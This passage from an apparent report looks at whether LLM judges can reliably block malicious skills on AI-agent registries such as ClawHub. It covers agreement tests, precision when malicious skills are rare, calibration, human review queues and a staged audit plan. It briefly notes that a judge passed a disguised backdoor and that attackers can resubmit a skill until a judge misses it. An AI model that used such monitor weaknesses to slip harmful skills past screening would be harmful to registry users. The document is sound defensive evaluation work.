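1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. The better match wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
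3. The judge beats that person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance margin.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The margin allows for the money and effort that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test is easiest to pass when the people are experts, because their time costs most. That makes sense for a labelling budget but seems backwards for security, where losing expert judgement would harm a registry most. The choice of margin also largely determines whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly all passed the test on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed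 with one below 0.05.

Rare labels cause a worse problem. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 skills, three of which are risky. A judge that labels every skill safe ties with each expert on 97 skills and loses on three. Ties count as wins, so the judge scores 0.97 against the expert's 1.00. That is well within the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes the test without flagging anything. It would still pass if 13 of the 100 skills were risky.

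Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data, where people gave 89% of a set of summaries the top score for consistency. An old Mistral model gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test for consistency, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, and a registry would have to use that version.

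Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the requirement that the same people label every item. Their test compares two panels:

1. A program draws items at random from the labelled sample, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each.
2. It copies this panel and replaces one human label per item with the judge's.
3. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one.
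4. It repeats these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha, plus a margin, is higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of the rounds.

```
margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)
```

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as 0.56. The judge that never flags anything would fail this test because the experts' alpha is 1, which leaves no margin, and the mixed panel's alpha is about 0.49.

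Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or in 95 if each judge used the prompting method that suited it best. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image dataset that had known correct labels. There, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

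The test therefore seems to work, but passing it shows only that the judge can stand in for one member of a panel. Registries have little reason to let one annotator block skills unchecked, and the studies of skills described earlier usually had several people settle the final label. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people. If the reviewers and the judge all overlook code hidden in a long script, the judge passes. Because the test relies on alpha, it also doesn't distinguish the judge's misses from its false alarms.

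A model can also pass overall but do poorly for some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all annotators, but three of them failed when compared with only the Latinx annotators. A judge could similarly agree with reviewers on ordinary skills but not on skills that handle passwords.

Other rules for calling a judge human-like depend just as much on the chosen cut-off. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models compare answers with known correct ones. A model qualified if its scores correlated strongly with people's scores and its average kappa with people was no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between people. Half of the models qualified, but the number ranged from 18 to 33 when the cut-off was varied between 0.5 and 1.96 standard deviations.

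### Precision when malicious skills are rare

ClawHub's judge labelled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. This is the registry's own automated count, so the true number may be higher or lower. Koc and colleagues mention that people have independently verified some malicious skills in the collection, but have not released those labels. Suppose that the count is right and that a new judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be better than any scanner in Xiong and Zhang's audit:

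```
malicious skills flagged = 0.95 × 206    ≈ 196
harmless skills flagged  = 0.05 × 67,247 ≈ 3,362
precision                = 196 / 3,558   ≈ 5.5%
```

A registry that blocked every flagged skill would remove about 17 harmless skills for each malicious one. If the true number of malicious skills were twice as high, precision would still be only about 10%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.3% for half of the flags to be right, and to about 0.015%, or ten false alarms in the whole registry, for 95% of them to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 20,000 harmless skills without a false alarm.

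### The cost rule

Low precision doesn't automatically rule out blocking, because a miss may do far more harm than a false block. Let *p* be the probability that a skill is risky, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless skill, and *M* the cost of publishing a risky one:

```
expected cost of blocking   = (1 − p) × F
expected cost of publishing = p × M

block if (1 − p) × F < p × M
which means p > F / (F + M)
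```

If missing a risky skill is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the registry should block a skill when it is more likely risky than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the registry should block when the probability of risk is above 10%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and blocking all 3,558 skills in the example would be justified on average, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

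People will disagree about how serious these harms are. A missed risk can expose the keys of everyone who installs the skill, while a false block takes up the author's time, damages their reputation and deprives users of a tool. Both harms grow with a skill's popularity. Xiong and Zhang found that half of ClawHub's listings had at most 515 downloads each, while the top tenth received 47% of all downloads. One threshold for the whole registry is therefore a rough compromise.

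### Is a judge's confidence a probability?

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the skills given a probability of 90% are risky. ClawHub's judge reports a confidence label instead of a probability, and the label is high for 87.1% of skills, medium for 12.5% and low for 0.4%. The judge rated 41,743 skills clean and 25,710 suspicious or malicious. Even if every clean verdict had high confidence, about 17,000 of the suspicious or malicious verdicts must have had it too. Because the high-confidence label covers at least 66% of all flags, it can't pick out the few that are safe to act on without review.

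Koc and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts at each level are right. A registry could find out by having experts label a random sample from each level without seeing the verdicts. If the experts confirmed 90 of 100 high-confidence malicious verdicts, the true share of correct verdicts at that level would probably be between 83% and 94%, below a 95% threshold.

Numerical confidence needs the same check. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus passed a disguised backdoor with a confidence of 0.82. This error proves little on its own, since even a perfectly calibrated judge is wrong 18% of the time at that confidence.

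Good calibration on a test set may also disappear on the registry. Suppose that half of the skills in a test set are malicious and that a score of 90% is right nine times in ten there. The odds are 9 to 1. On a registry where only 206 of 67,453 skills are malicious, the same score means much less:

```
odds        = 9 × 206 / 67,247 = 0.028
probability = 0.028 / 1.028    = 2.7%
```

This calculation assumes that malicious skills look the same in both places, and that harmless skills do too. If real attacks are harder to recognise than constructed ones, even 2.7% may be too high.

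### Sending uncertain cases to people

A registry can also ask a person, which changes the cost rule. Suppose that a false block costs 100 units, a miss 900 and a review 5. Without reviewers, the registry should block above a probability of 10%. With reviewers who are always right, it should choose the cheapest of three actions:

```
publish if p < 5 / 900      = 0.6%
block   if p > 1 − 5 / 100  = 95%
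review everything in between
```

Cheap, accurate review therefore raises the threshold for automatic blocking from 10% to 95%. If reviewers make mistakes or take days, review is less worthwhile and the middle range shrinks. The example also assumes that nobody can install the skill while it waits for review.

A registry can set a rule for automatic blocking without relying on the judge's stated confidence. It might run the judge ten times on each skill and propose to block only when all ten verdicts are "malicious". Experts then label a random sample of the skills proposed for blocking. If all 59 skills in a sample are malicious, the registry can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such blocks are wrong, because a higher error rate would produce a perfect sample less than one time in twenty. To be equally confident that no more than 1% are wrong, it needs a sample of 299 skills without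 an error.

The registry can then test whether nine matching verdicts are enough, then eight, as long as it fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of approving any rule that exceeds the limit below 5%. If the registry instead tried every rule and kept the one with the best result, that rule might have passed by luck.

The guarantee depends on correct expert labels and on future skills resembling the sample, and attackers have a strong incentive to write skills that don't resemble it. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all blocks. That rate could be 2% while most of the wrong blocks fall on legitimate security tools, which a judge can easily misclassify as attacks.

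When malicious verdicts are rare, a registry has few to check, which limits how low an error rate it can demonstrate. Even if experts confirmed all 206 of ClawHub's malicious verdicts, the registry could conclude only that no more than about 1.4% of future ones would be wrong.

Escalation also doesn't catch risks that the judge confidently misses, because those cases never reach a person. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved review. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries treat missing or malformed files as unresolved rather than clean, and send them to a separate queue. A judge's unreadable answers belong in that queue too.

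### Matching the evidence to the action

The evidence a registry needs depends on what it does with a verdict:

| Action | What a false alarm does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a review queue | A reviewer reads a harmless skill sooner than necessary | Risky skills are more common near the front of the queue than in a random order |
| Show a warning | Users avoid a useful skill or learn to ignore warnings | Measured precision for each kind of warning, and wording that matches what the judge looks for |
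| Hold for review | Publication is late | Measured precision, and enough reviewers to clear the holds on time |
| Block outright | The author loses the listing, perhaps permanently | A tested limit on wrong blocks for this exact judge on this registry, and a working appeal |

The judge with a precision of 5.5% is unfit to block skills on its own, unless a miss does about 17 or more times as much harm as a false block and nobody can review the flags. But it would be excellent for prioritizing human review. Reviewers who read only the 3,558 flagged skills, about 5% of the registry, would find 95% of all the malicious skills in it. Malicious skills would be about 18 times as common among the flagged skills as in the registry as a whole.

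A missed risk also matters more as people rely on the judge more. If the judge only orders a review queue, reviewers may still catch a risky skill it ranked low, but if its verdict decides publication, users may assume that every available skill has been vetted.

### What registries do with verdicts

ClawHub uses several of these actions. OpenClaw defines Pass as no visible issue above low risk and states that it is not a guarantee. It advises users to read the findings under Review and to take extra care under Warn, and tells them not to install anything marked Malicious. Separate statuses cover audits that are unfinished or have failed.

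According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe findings can lead to a hold that hides a listing, or makes a publisher's later releases start hidden, until somebody resolves the issue. ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive. Authors can download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and upload a new version. OpenClaw does not specify whether a person always confirms a malicious verdict before the block takes effect.

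ClawHub is more explicit about when it acts on accounts. It checks for signs of publisher abuse every day and automatically warns publishers who reach the threshold for a possible ban. If a publisher still meets that threshold at the next eligible scan after the warning deadline, ClawHub may act on the account automatically. Lower-confidence signals cannot trigger automatic action.

No outside scanner can block installation by itself. Tencent's A.I.G, for example, only supplies evidence to ClawHub's own judge. But OpenClaw automatically rejects every skill that contains packaged Python bytecode (compiled code), because the current version of A.I.G can't inspect it. This automatic block is much safer than one based on a judge's verdict, because a program can check for the file with almost no error and the skill's author knows exactly what to remove.

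The skills.sh marketplace automatically removes skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Anyone who opens such a skill's page directly sees a warning before installing it. The installation tool also displays audit results and risk levels.

Maintainers of older software repositories have learned how quickly false alarms can exhaust reviewers. PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, introduced automated malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher, and reported that administrators considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% too high.

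With 20,000 new releases a week, that rate would produce only two false alarms a week. But an administrator was willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which would fill those 20 minutes at a minute each. A false-alarm rate of 5% would add 1,000 alerts a week, or about 17 hours of work. The tools that Vu and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates between 15% and 97%.

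The requirement comes from three interviews at one repository run largely by volunteers, so it isn't a universal standard. The administrators noted that many malicious packages had almost no real downloads, so a typical miss does less harm. They wanted to stop frequent, low-effort attacks and did not expect to catch everything.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, show how much the right setting depends on who reviews the alerts. They tuned one machine-learning detector for two users and ran it for 37 days:

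| | PyPI maintainers | Company security team |
|---|---|---|
| Target false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Packages analysed | 91,949 | 1,596 |
| False alarms per day | 2.18 | 1.24 |

The company accepted a false-alarm rate 100 times as high and still had fewer false alarms to read, because it checked far fewer packages. On PyPI, the detector also found 2.48 malicious packages a day, so slightly more than half of its alerts were right. That share is impressive for a review queue but far too low for blocking packages without review. At a minute per alert, the reviews would take about 33 minutes a week, which is modest but more than the 20 minutes that Vu and colleagues' interviewees described.

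### The case for and against gating

The strongest argument for automatic blocking is that there are too many listings for people to review. Xiong and Zhang found that 26,229 of the ClawHub listings visible in June 2026 dated from March alone, or about 850 a day. At 15 minutes each, experts would need more than 200 hours a day to review them. User feedback doesn't make up for the lack of expert review, since 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. An attack can also reach its first victims within minutes, before a reviewer starts work.

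Supporters of automatic blocking can add that human reviewers also disagree with one another. A registry that waited for a judge that agreed with every expert would be holding it to a standard the experts themselves don't meet. Using an imperfect judge that stops most attacks may well be better than publishing everything.

The team running a registry hears about wrong blocks because skill authors complain, but it rarely learns which malicious skills its judge missed. A team that adjusts its judge in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient. Users may also become less careful if they believe the registry has removed everything dangerous.

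Honest authors who are wrongly blocked may have no other way to reach users, and a vague verdict gives them little to correct. They may give up after one block, while attackers try again. If a judge catches an attack 90% of the time and its errors vary randomly between runs, an attacker who uploads it seven times has a better than even chance of getting it through.

Koc and colleagues argue against letting any single scanner allow or block skills, because the registry would then miss whatever that scanner misses. Combining scanners helps, but it's still necessary to measure how often the final verdict is wrong.

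The volume of skills is a much stronger argument for automatic sorting than for automatic blocking. ClawHub's judge gave only 206 malicious verdicts across the whole registry. At 15 to 30 minutes each, an expert could check all of them in about 50 to 100 hours. The need for speed is a reason to hide a skill immediately, but a person could still review it the next day. An automatic hold with prompt review therefore seems better than an automatic block for most malicious verdicts. Outright blocking is easier to defend when a program can verify the reason, such as a file that matches known malware.

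### A sample audit plan

A registry that still wants its judge to block skills without review could use the following plan, which is meant to keep wrong blocks at or below 5%. The plan assumes that the registry has written down what counts as malicious. The model, prompt, settings and evidence must stay fixed throughout.

| Stage | Sample | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Test the codebook | 100 skills, half of them flagged by the judge, labelled separately by three experts | Alpha of at least 0.80 on whether to block |
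| Trial without automatic blocks | The next 124 skills that the judge would block | No more than two are harmless |
| Test for misses | 59 unrelated real attacks and 600 skills that the judge passed | The judge catches all 59 attacks, and none of the 600 passes is malicious |
| Limited launch | Every automatic block, reviewed within a working day and counted in batches of 50 | No more than two wrong blocks in a batch |

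If the experts disagree too often in the first stage, the registry should revise the codebook and test it on new skills. An alpha of 0.80 only suggests that the experts can apply the codebook consistently enough to evaluate the language model's judgments.

During the trial, the registry holds skills that the judge calls malicious but does not block them automatically. Two experts label each held skill without seeing the verdict, and a third settles disagreements. The registry should mix in other skills so that the experts can't infer the verdict. The judge passes if at most two of 124 malicious verdicts are wrong. If 5% or more of its malicious verdicts were wrong, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing. A smaller trial of 59 skills with no errors allowed gives the same assurance, but a judge that was wrong only 1% of the time would fail it 45% of the time, compared with 13% for the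 larger trial. The larger trial takes the first two experts about 60 to 120 hours in total.

The registry may end the trial as soon as it finds a third wrong block, because the judge has already failed. It must not end the trial early just because the results look good. After a failure, it can change the judge and run the trial again on new skills.

Catching 59 out of 59 attacks would show that sensitivity to similar attacks is probably at least 95%. Near-copies count as one attack, and constructed attacks don't count. A registry with fewer than 59 suitable examples can't claim 95% sensitivity, and few registries will have that many, given that Wu and colleagues had only 44.

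Half of the 600 passes should come from skills with warning signs, such as a flag from another scanner or access to passwords, and half from the rest. This sample can expose a serious weakness but can't prove that the passes are safe. If the second group contains 60,000 skills, up to about 600 of them could be malicious even if experts find none in their sample of 300. Given ClawHub's count of malicious skills, even if a judge passed every skill, there would be a 40% chance that 300 random passes included no malicious ones. To show that fewer than 0.1% of passes are malicious, experts would have to read about 3,000 without finding a malicious one, which would take 750 to 1,500 hours.

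After launch, three wrong blocks in a batch of 50 should suspend automatic blocking. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in about 1.4% of batches, while one wrong 10% of the time would trigger it in 89%. Reviewers should also keep reading a sample of passes every week, since the batches contain only blocks and so don't include misses.

The registry should suspend automatic blocking immediately if the model, prompt, settings or evidence changes, if the judge's verdicts on the anchor set shift, or if a backlog keeps reviewers from checking blocks or answering appeals on time. Malicious verdicts then lead to holds again, and the registry repeats the trial before restoring automatic blocking. If reviewers can't keep up with the holds either, the registry should slow down new publications until they catch up.
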